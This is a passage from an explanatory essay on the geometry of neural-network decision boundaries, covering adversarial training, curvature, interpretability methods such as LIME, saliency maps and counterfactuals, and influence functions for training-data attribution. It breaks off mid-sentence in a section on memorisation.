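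In an ordinarily trained network, the boundary was very close in many of these directions. The reported accuracy figures imply that a change of length 0.25 was enough to cross it for 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length is as long as one that alters every value by about one of the 255 brightness steps. In an adversarially trained network, a change of the same length crossed the boundary for only 12 images in the first direction and none in the tenth.

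For the boundary to be close to the image in so many perpendicular directions, it must bend, or there must be several sheets around the image, leading to different classes. If it were a single flat sheet, the shortest route from the image would meet it at a right angle, and every direction perpendicular to that route would run parallel to the sheet and never reach it.

They also tested 100 random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found. As they added directions, from the first to the 50th, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or behind thin spikes in the boundary. It doesn't rule out islands around mislabelled training examples, because they measured only around correctly classified test images.

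The distances exclude directions in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values, which could be up to 60% of the directions measured for the ordinary network. They also cover only fifty directions out of 3,072, and the boundary is usually much further away in a direction chosen at random from the whole input space.

Curvature describes how sharply the boundary bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a tight bend has a high curvature and a flat surface has none. Let F be the difference between the scores of two classes, so that their boundary is where F = 0. In a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the size of the curvature is

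|vᵀHv| / ‖∇F‖

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a circle, F = x² + y² − r², the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2r, which gives 1/r as it should.

The curvature formula doesn't work for a ReLU network, because it gives zero on every flat piece and the second derivatives don't exist at the creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function for this part of the study. The piece counts and curvature measurements describe different networks, so they can't be checked against each other directly.

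At the boundary points measured around 50 images, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near the images than between two images of different classes, and much more curved in the directions found by the search than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near the images and between them.

The training method affected the curvature more than the choice between two network designs did. The study had only one CIFAR-10 network for each combination of design and training method, so it can't show how much the curvature varies between runs. For some of the distance measurements, five networks trained on MNIST with different random seeds gave similar results.

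### Connected regions and nearly straight boundaries

In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found that the boundary near images is flat in most directions and bends strongly in only a few. This agrees with the newer measurements, because a boundary with thousands of dimensions can have dozens of strongly curved directions and still be nearly flat in almost all the others. Burfitt and colleagues rely on the 2018 result to justify their way of measuring distance.

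The 2018 study also tested whether the inputs assigned to one class form a single region. It looked for paths between images of the same class along which the prediction never changes, and concluded that the regions of deep image classifiers are connected. The straight path between two such images often passes through another class, so a slice containing both images could show two separate patches even though the region is connected. The method only tests paths between chosen images, so it would miss a small, separate pocket that contains none of them.

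*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) makes a much stronger claim, that the boundaries of well-trained networks are approximately linear. The main example is a network that fitted its CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. For each training image of a cat or dog, Yao took the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and projected them onto the two directions in which they vary most across those images. Late in training, the projected cats and dogs overlapped in places, but by the end a nearly straight line separated them.

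However, the boundary between cats and dogs in that 512-dimensional space is flat at every stage of training, because the final layer is a linear classifier. Training changes how the earlier layers arrange the images on either side of it.

Yao's picture shows that the network had moved the training cats and dogs far apart, but we can infer little from it about the boundary in the space of images. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so a flat surface in the 512-dimensional space can correspond to a very crooked one among the images. The neat separation was also limited to the training set. Yao gives a test accuracy of about 87% for cats with this type of network.

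### Does adversarial training make the boundary more complicated?

The piece counts and the curvature measurements both suggest that adversarial training simplifies the boundary. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, conclude the opposite. They argue that a large margin can require extra bends, as it did in the staircase example.

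A smaller case shows how to detect such bends. It has one example of class A at (0, 0) and two of class B at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). The straight boundary with the largest margin is the line y = 1/2, which is only 0.5 from each example. A boundary made of two straight pieces that meet at (0, 5) can be about 1.58 from each.

The point (0, 1), halfway between the two B examples, is on the A side of the bent boundary. But any straight boundary with both B examples on one side must have the point between them on that side too. So if a classifier gets all three examples right and assigns (0, 1) to class A, its boundary must bend.

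Kienitz and colleagues looked for points like this in CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took its 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class and found the blend of those neighbours that was closest to the image. They kept a blend only if its distance from the image was less than half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. This left 132 points.

Kienitz and colleagues then tested 13 published networks trained to resist adversarial examples, along with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. In the four pairs for which the paper gives figures, the robust networks assigned 79% to 94% of the blends to the original image's class, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary networks. The researchers conclude that the robust networks had more complicated boundaries.

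This evidence is indirect. It includes no measurement of curvature or count of pieces, and 132 points can't represent the whole boundary. Most of the blends are blurred images with no recognizable object. The argument also works only if the network classifies all the neighbours in the blend correctly, since a flat boundary may be enough if even one of them is on the wrong side. This could matter because adversarially trained networks often misclassify more of their training examples, as in the MNIST experiment with random labels.

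One reason the studies disagree is that the geometric argument concerns the simplest boundary that would achieve a given margin, while ordinary training doesn't usually find the simplest boundary that fits the data. On the spiral, it produced many bends that the problem did not require. Adversarial training can make some bends necessary while removing a larger number of unnecessary ones. Differences in measurement matter less, and can't fully explain the disagreement, because Kienitz and colleagues define complexity as the number of flat pieces, which is what Piwek and colleagues counted.

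The balance between these effects depends on the data. Kienitz and colleagues found 2,501 points for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, by the same criterion that gave 132 for CIFAR-10. They found none for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so their argument is no reason to expect extra complexity on those last two datasets.

For CIFAR-10, the proof guarantees a more complicated boundary only if training uses adversarial changes of length 0.578 or more. Paiton and colleagues used changes of length 0.5, so the guarantee does not apply to their networks. Some extra bending might still be necessary at 0.5, because where images of different classes are closest together, a flat boundary could be at most 0.289 from the images on both sides.

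The two studies also examined different regions. Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply the boundary bends, mainly where it comes closest to test images, while the 132 blends lie in the sparse areas between classes. A boundary could be flatter near every image and still make more wide turns in between.

How complicated a boundary appears depends greatly on the measure, as a further result from Paiton and colleagues shows. They recorded which classes lay across the boundary in the 50 directions around each image. Adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring classes more even for eight of the ten original classes with one network design, and for six with the other. The arrangement of classes around an image was therefore often more varied, even though the boundary surface was flatter.

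Adversarial training probably makes the boundary flatter near images, since Paiton and colleagues measured this directly. Whether it also reduces the total number of bends is much less certain, because the exact counts suggesting that it does come from problems with two features, and the counting method doesn't yet work on images.

### Boundaries of language models

The boundaries of language models are harder to measure because the input is text, and there is no obvious distance between two sentences. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models numbers to classify instead. In each prompt, they listed labeled points in a plane and asked for the label of a new point. They repeated this for a grid of new points to draw the boundary. Because the task had only two features, they needed no projection or slice.

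The labelled examples in the prompt take the place of a training set, and the model's weights do not change. The resulting boundaries were often irregular, even when a straight line could have separated the two classes. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't reliably make them smoother.

A complicated true boundary can't explain the irregularity, since some of the tasks had a very simple one. But the study covers only models available in 2024, and those released since are far more capable. It also shows how the models classify pairs of numbers, which may be a poor guide to how they separate, say, spam from ordinary email.

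## Why does a complicated boundary make a classifier hard to interpret?

People want different things from an interpretation of a classifier. A regulator may want to see the whole rule and check it against the law. A loan officer may want to predict what the model will do with the next applicant, and a refused applicant may want an explanation of one decision. A model can be easy to understand in one of these ways and very hard to understand in another. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word.

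A complicated boundary takes a long rule to describe. For the adversarially trained spiral network of Piwek and colleagues, the exact rule would be a list of 254 line segments, and a reader would have trouble noticing that they form a spiral. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take in the entire model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large decision trees fail the first part of this test but may pass the second. A tree with 20 levels of tests can have 1,048,576 final boxes, but each applicant goes through at most 20 tests.

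A complicated boundary makes it harder to predict the model's output for new cases from known ones. If two applicants fall on the approved side of a flat boundary, so does anyone whose features lie on the straight line between theirs. A boundary with bends or islands makes this inference unreliable. After the relabelling in the ten-point example, nearest neighbour predicted class 0 at 2 and at 4, but class 1 at 3.

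A curved boundary limits how useful local and counterfactual explanations can be, even though each concerns only the part of the boundary near one input. A local explanation describes how the classifier behaves near that input, usually with a linear formula. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision.

### One rule with many local explanations

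Suppose a classifier has two features, x and y, and its boundary is the circle x² + y² = 1. The classifier's score is F = x² + y² − 1, which is positive outside the circle and negative inside. The whole rule can be stated in one sentence because the class depends only on how far the input is from the centre.

The score rises at a rate of 2x in the x direction and 2y in the y direction. At (1, 0) these slopes are 2 and 0, so a local linear explanation gives all the weight to x. At (0, 1) it gives all the weight to y. Both explanations are correct where they apply, but anyone who saw only one would misunderstand the rule, which treats the two features alike.

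The explanation at (1, 0) amounts to replacing the score with the flat formula 2(x − 1). The difference between the true score and this formula is (x − 1)² + y², which is the squared distance from (1, 0). More generally,

error ≈ ½ × curvature of the score × distance²

where the curvature of the score is the size of its second derivative in the direction of travel. Here it is 2 in every direction, so the error is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. An error of that size can change the predicted class. At (0.9, 0.5), the flat formula gives −0.2, which would put the input inside the circle, but the true score is 0.06, which puts it outside.

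(The circle itself has a curvature of 1 by the measure that Paiton and colleagues used. The gap between the circle and the straight line touching it at (1, 0) is therefore about half as large, at roughly 0.005 and 0.13.)

A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces, and its score is linear within each one. A local explanation is exact within its piece but may be badly wrong just beyond the edge, so how far it applies depends on the size of the piece.

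### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain the classification of a text, LIME makes many copies of it and deletes random words from each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question. It then fits a linear formula g that predicts these probabilities from which words are present, and chooses the weights to minimise

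Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, and π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. LIME limits the formula to a few words, and their weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Explaining individual predictions can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The support vector machine's kernel allowed a curved boundary, but people could see the fault without knowing the boundary's shape.

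Curvature does more damage when somebody relies on the explanation to describe a whole neighbourhood. Suppose that LIME's weighted samples around (1, 0) follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction, and that LIME fits the circle classifier's score. The best linear formula then has a weight of 2 on x and 0 on y, whatever the value of σ. But the share of the variation in the score that it accounts for is

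1 / (1 + σ²)

which is 99% for σ = 0.1, 80% for σ = 0.5 and 50% for σ = 1. The explanation looks the same in all three cases, even though the widest samples include inputs where y matters as much as x.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the samples and showing the result to the user, who would have no other warning of a poor fit in the circle example.

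LIME also samples at random, so a second run may give different weights for the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

### Explanations that change between similar inputs

A gradient explanation uses calculus, not samples, to find how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. For an image classifier, the result is often a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels are the ones that affect the score most. These rates are exact at the input itself but may be different a short distance away. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

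Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested how much explanations change between similar inputs. They applied LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, to two classifiers of points in a plane. The explanations were stable for a linear support vector machine, but for a two-layer neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed.

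They also searched for the small change to a photograph that would alter its saliency map the most. In one case, a network classified both the original and the altered photograph as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. The photographs looked almost identical, but their saliency maps were very different.

A local explanation can change from place to place and still be correct. On the circle, it has to change because the slopes do. But the bull mastiff example shows that a correct map may apply to little more than one exact photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this may be acceptable for an engineer tracing a fault, but not for someone who wants to learn what the model generally relies on. Their search looked for the worst case, so typical changes in the explanation are probably smaller.

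Some of the instability in explanations comes from the explanation method. In one set of experiments, LIME and similar methods that query the classifier on altered inputs were generally less stable than gradient methods. LIME was especially unstable on images, where its explanations consist of a few large patches.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new explanation would be. They started with a photograph x and a target map t, then adjusted the photograph in small steps to reduce

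‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the adjusted photograph, h is its explanation map, g is the network's output, and γ sets the balance between the two goals. Reducing the part with h brings the explanation closer to the target, while reducing the part with g keeps the output nearly constant.

In one study, researchers manipulated explanation maps to match chosen targets, testing each of six explanation methods on 100 images with a network trained on ImageNet. The maps came to resemble their targets closely, while the predicted class never changed and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The researchers gave a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat, and turned another map into a written message that the explanation had been manipulated.

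They trace this to curvature. Consider the surface of all inputs with the same score as the photograph. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so the explanation can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. If n(p) is the gradient at p scaled to length 1, then for smooth networks

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the area and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface. The circle gives a quick check. It has a curvature of 1, and the path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a quarter of the way round, or about 1.57. The scaled gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of about 1.41, which is within the limit.

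The theorem sets a maximum on how much the explanation can change, so high curvature allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. Low curvature does guarantee a steady explanation over short paths, which suggests reducing the curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues made a copy of the network, replaced each ReLU with a smoothed version to remove the sharp creases, and calculated the explanation from that copy. This largely restored the original explanations, and the smoothed explanations were much harder to manipulate. The drawback is that the explanation describes the smoothed copy, while the unsmoothed network still makes the decisions.

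### When the nearest boundary point doesn't help

A natural way to find a counterfactual explanation is to look for the nearest point on the boundary. For a linear classifier, the direction to that point is the same for every input on the same side, so a change that gets one rejected applicant accepted also moves other rejected applicants toward acceptance.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change its classification. If the boundary is curved, this change can be completely different for two nearly identical inputs. For a circular boundary centred at (0, 0), the shortest way out is to increase x from (0.01, 0) but to increase y from (0, 0.01). At the centre, every point on the circle is equally close, so any choice of counterfactual is arbitrary.

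An island in the boundary can make the advice absurd. In the ten-point example after the relabelling, suppose that x is the number of years in the current job, class 1 means approval, and the new label at 3 is a clerical error. Using nearest neighbour, the bank refuses an applicant with four years. The nearest boundary point is 3.5, so the counterfactual explanation says that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had spent slightly over half a year less in the job. This describes the classifier correctly, but only because of the clerical error. The other boundary point, at 5.5 years, would make more sense to the applicant but is three times as far away.

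With images, the nearest counterfactual may look the same as the original. Paiton and colleagues searched 50 directions around each CIFAR-10 image and found that the changes that crossed the ordinarily trained network's boundary were generally too small to notice. A person comparing the two images couldn't learn how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog, for example. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at about the 20th direction.

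Boundary points are sometimes more informative. Humayun and colleagues took images from the boundary between tops and trousers in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, and these had recognisable features of both. But some of the images they took from the boundary between 2 and 3 in a network trained on MNIST were clearly a 3. A person looking for the difference between the digits would learn little from those.

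### Which questions can a computer answer?

Even a program with full access to a classifier may be unable to explain the classifier's decisions in a reasonable time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear classifiers and ReLU networks by how hard it is to answer certain questions about them. Each classifier chose between two classes using yes/no features, such as whether an applicant has savings. A set of features is "sufficient" for a decision if their values guarantee that decision regardless of the other features.

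| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the fewest features that must change to alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many possible inputs get approved? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

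"Fast" means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of hard problems. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for these, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking every combination of feature values soon becomes impractical, since 60 yes/no features have about 1.2 × 10^18 combinations.

Questions about a linear classifier's decisions are easy to answer because a program only has to sort the features by weight. Suppose a bank gives applicants 3 points for having no debt, 2 for a steady job and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with all three has 6 points. To find the fewest changes that would lead to refusal, the program starts with the feature worth most. Without the 3 points for having no debt, the applicant has only 3 left, so one change is enough. The program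 can also find the fewest features that guarantee approval. No single feature is enough, but having no debt and a steady job is, because together they give 5 points even without savings.

No such shortcut works for ReLU networks in general, because they can represent any logical formula. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − a) gives "not a", and a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) gives "a and b". Questions about networks therefore include notoriously hard problems about logical formulas. This difficulty comes from what networks are able to represent, and a particular network that has learned a simple boundary may be much easier to analyze.

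Trees and linear classifiers each do better on one question, so the results don't establish that either is easier to interpret than the other. The counting problem for linear classifiers is also less serious than it looks, because a program can quickly find a close approximation. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this for networks in general. Using a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues also show that the fewest-changes question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided the weights don't have too many digits and an unproven assumption about the scale holds.

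Simple models can become hard to interpret when combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that a program can efficiently explain an ensemble, a group of models that make a joint prediction, if it consists of a few decision trees. Explaining an ensemble of a few linear classifiers is hard in the worst case. Each linear classifier has a flat boundary, but their joint boundary can bend.

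All these results concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have measured how well people understand a model. A program might find the smallest sufficient set of features within a second, but if that set contained 400 features, it would be no use to an applicant.

### Do people understand simpler models better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. They asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that the rounded predictions were almost always the same for both models, which meant that only the presentation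 differed. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw this formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same results.

Understanding the formula didn't lead to better decisions. On typical apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the short formula overvalued it at $1,516,000. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers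 distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the layout removed the difference between the groups.

These experiments give good evidence that people can predict the output of a short formula more easily than that of a long one. They are less relevant to complicated boundaries, because every model was linear and predicted a price instead of a class. The experiments varied how much participants had to read, not how much the effect of each input changed across the input space.

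In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) compared models that differ much more in complexity. They showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how it worked, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some of the algorithms used large language models, while others did little more than count certain words.

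The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm used a concept they already knew, the concept was a single idea instead of a mixture, and the algorithm applied it much as a person would. Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions and close to chance for those that failed at least one. People could predict some of the language-model algorithms but failed to predict some of the word counts.

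This is strong evidence that people can predict a classifier's usual behaviour without knowing the shape of its boundary. The boundary between political and non-political posts is probably very intricate as a rule about words, but people can guess the result because they know what politics is. Knowing the concept probably helps least where the classifier departs from it, such as in an isolated region around a mislabelled example. Popowski and colleagues studied rankings, so their results may not fully apply to yes-or-no decisions about close cases.

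People can also predict most of an accurate classifier's answers without understanding how it works, simply by knowing the right answers. If a classifier identifies birds correctly 95% of the time, a birdwatcher who recognizes every bird can predict 95% of its answers without knowing anything about the classifier. The user study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore records separately whether participants identify the bird and whether they predict the model's choice, including its mistakes.

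Researchers now also test whether explanations help people predict a language model's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes experiments by Hong and Roth in which a model's answers were much easier to predict from its written reasoning than from a list of the words that had influenced it most. Human studies are hard to run on a large scale, so many researchers use a second language model to make the predictions. According to the paper, this second model can predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

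### Flat boundaries with ten thousand weights

A flat boundary can also be hard to interpret. Calculating one prediction by hand for a linear classifier with 10,000 features would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per multiplication. Lipton argues that linear models with very many features and deep decision trees may both be less transparent than a compact neural network. The poor results for the eight-feature price formula suggest that people can struggle with far fewer features.

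Individual weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Each weight describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, so its meaning depends on which other features the model includes.

This objection shows that a flat boundary does not always make the whole rule easy to grasp, but it is weaker when the task is to explain one decision. In a linear classifier, each feature has the same weight for every applicant, and a program can quickly find the smallest change that would alter the decision. The program could also show an applicant the five features that counted most against them, and the weights behind that list would remain correct however much the applicant's circumstances changed. With a curved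 boundary, even a complete list of slopes may be accurate only for small changes in those circumstances. A large number of features and a curved boundary are therefore separate obstacles to interpretation, and a classifier can have just one of them.

### Boundaries that are simple inside the network

A boundary may also look complicated only because of the features used to describe it. If we replace x and y in the circle example with u = x² and v = y², the boundary becomes

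u + v = 1

which is a straight line. One linear explanation now covers every input, and it correctly gives the two new features equal weight.

A neural network's hidden layers compute new features in a similar way. Much current interpretability research looks for meaning in these features instead of in the input pixels or words. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model predicts where to start a new line in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in its internal feature space. Later steps combine this count with other information so that a flat boundary separates the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. The same decision would be very hard to write down as a rule about the original text.

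This is a serious objection to judging interpretability by the boundary in the input space, especially for images, since nobody expects to understand how a classifier recognises a cat from a formula in 3,072 pixel values. But a flat boundary among internal features helps only if people can work out what the features mean. The boundary between two classes is always flat in the features that feed into a linear last layer, as in the network that Yao studied, even if the network has memorised random labels.

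Researchers have done this for some fairly concrete concepts, but it is less clear how far the approach extends. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies concepts at the level of single tokens (words or parts of words) and leaves open whether its findings hold for more abstract ones, such as persuasion or a model's refusal to answer.

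The step from the input to the internal features is also still complicated. When an invisible change to a photograph alters the predicted class, it must also alter the internal features, because the last layer computes its prediction from those features alone. An explanation based on them might then correctly state that the network detected a cat's ears in a picture where a person sees only a dog. With tabular data, the original inputs may also be easier to understand than the internal features. A loan applicant already understands income and debt, so an explanation that replaced them with internal features would have to be translated back before the applicant could use it.

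## Why can a small change in the training data move the boundary?

Retraining on slightly different data changes a classifier's scores, and the boundary moves to wherever the scores now tie. The distance it moves depends on how much the scores change and on how steep they are. Let F again be the difference between the scores of two classes, so that their boundary is where F = 0. Suppose that a change in the training data changes F by d at a point on the old boundary. A small step v from that point changes F by about ∇F · v, where ∇F is the gradient with respect to the input. The step therefore reaches the new boundary if

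d + ∇F · v = 0

The shortest such step runs parallel to the gradient, which gives

distance moved ≈ |d| / ‖∇F‖

If d = 0.05, the boundary moves 0.1 where the gradient has size 0.5, but 5 where the gradient has size 0.01. Similarly, a tide that rises 5 cm covers 10 cm of a beach that climbs half a metre per metre, but 5 m of a beach that climbs one centimetre per metre.

The approximation assumes that the slope stays about the same over the distance the boundary moves, so it is more reliable for the short shift than for the long one. It also can't predict a new island, like the one that appeared around 3 in the ten-point example, because it only estimates how an existing boundary moves. A small gradient matters only relative to d, since rescaling all the scores multiplies both by the same factor.

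Chen and Shah's result implies that a boundary can move a long way with very little loss of accuracy. Suppose that the original boundary was the Bayes boundary and that F was the true difference in probability between the classes. For applicants between the old and new boundaries, the move then raises the chance of error by at most 0.05, and by about 0.025 on average. If 4% of applicants fall in that strip, the bank changes its decision on all of them, but its overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

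### Estimating the effect of one example

The direct way to find d for one training example is to delete the example and retrain. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining, using a technique from statistics. If z is one of n training examples, the effect of removing it on the score at x is

d ≈ (1/n) × ∇_θF(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θL(z)

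Here θ denotes the model's weights. The last term, ∇_θL(z), is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and it is large when the model fits z badly. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change, so H⁻¹ is large in directions where the loss hardly rises. The first gradient, ∇_θF(x), converts the change in the weights into a change in the score at x. Koh and Liang write the formula for the loss on a test example, but the same steps give the change in F. For a relabelled or moved example, the old gradient minus the new one replaces ∇_θL(z).

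A very simple classifier shows how this works. It averages the training examples in each class and gives a new input the class of the nearer average. For the original ten points, the averages are 3 and 8, so the boundary is at 5.5. Let the loss be half the squared distance between an example and the average of its class. For the example at 1, the gradient is 3 − 1 = 2. The Hessian for the class 0 average is 0.5, because half of the examples belong to that class. Removing the example should therefore raise the average by

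(1/10) × (1/0.5) × 2 = 0.4

which moves the boundary to 5.7. The exact answer is 5.75, since the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3.5. With 500 examples in each class, the estimate would be wrong by only 0.2%.

One training example can have a large effect on the scores if the loss barely changes as the weights change. Where the score barely changes as the input changes, even a small effect on the scores moves the boundary a long way.

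### Why the estimate often fails for deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, meets these conditions if training penalises large weights. When Koh and Liang deleted examples of MNIST digits from the training data and retrained such a model, the changes in loss closely matched their predictions.

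Deep networks generally don't meet the conditions. They have many sets of weights with very low loss, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that their Hessians are not invertible, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. This amounts to penalising any move away from the current weights.

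*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often inaccurate for deeper ones. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause. For each of several networks trained on MNIST, they deleted 20 random examples one at a time. They compared the estimated change in test loss with the results of three procedures: retraining from scratch with the same starting weights, continuing to train the existing network without the example, and removing the example's influence while penalising changes to the network's weights and its other predictions. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and each result, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

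| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued training | Kept close to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the last column and the others is far too large to be chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually want. These estimates are still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but an applicant can't rely on them to learn how one record would affect the result if a bank retrained its network from scratch.

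Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network, but it had only 2,616 weights, and they continued training it instead of retraining it from scratch. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that the estimates follow the change in a network's weights only for a limited amount of further training.

Random variation between training runs also means that d has no single value for a network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore predict how a data change affects the distribution of outputs across runs. They found training examples that drastically changed this distribution without necessarily changing the average. Their approach also justifies influence functions without requiring a bowl-shaped loss.

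To study the boundary, it is also better to apply the formula to F than to the loss. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, where they could calculate exactly the effect of an extra training step on each example. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on a class score.

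Influence estimates are harder to check in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They tested whether influence methods could pick out those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

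### When a few examples hold the boundary in place

In a support vector machine, a few examples determine the whole boundary. Suppose class 0 has examples at (0, 0) and (10, 0), while class 1 has examples at (0, 2) and (10, 2). The line separating the classes that is furthest from its closest examples is y = 1. If we add a class 0 example at (10, 1.5), this line moves to y = 1.75.

The input (0, 1.4) has now changed from class 1 to class 0, although the new example is 10 units away. A flat boundary can't bend around one example, so here it moves along its whole length. Nearest neighbour would leave this input in class 1, because the closest training example is still the one at (0, 2). The support vector machine here has to classify every training example correctly. The usual version allows some mistakes, with a penalty for each, so it might leave the new example on the wrong side and move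 the line less.

Influence functions work particularly poorly for support vectors. The usual loss for a support vector machine is zero for examples beyond the gap and rises in a straight line for the others, with a corner where the two parts meet. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the formula contains no information about how close an example is to becoming a support vector or ceasing to be one. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples from a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they rounded off the corner, the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining.

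In other classifiers, a few examples can determine the predictions for one group of people. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would have to return to hospital. Of the 24 children originally in the data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, the influence formula ranked the four children in the training set highest, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

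### Memorising rare examples

The four children had so much influence because the training set contained few similar patients. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate learner often has to rely on single examples in this way. Feldman defines how far a learner memorises the label of a training example as

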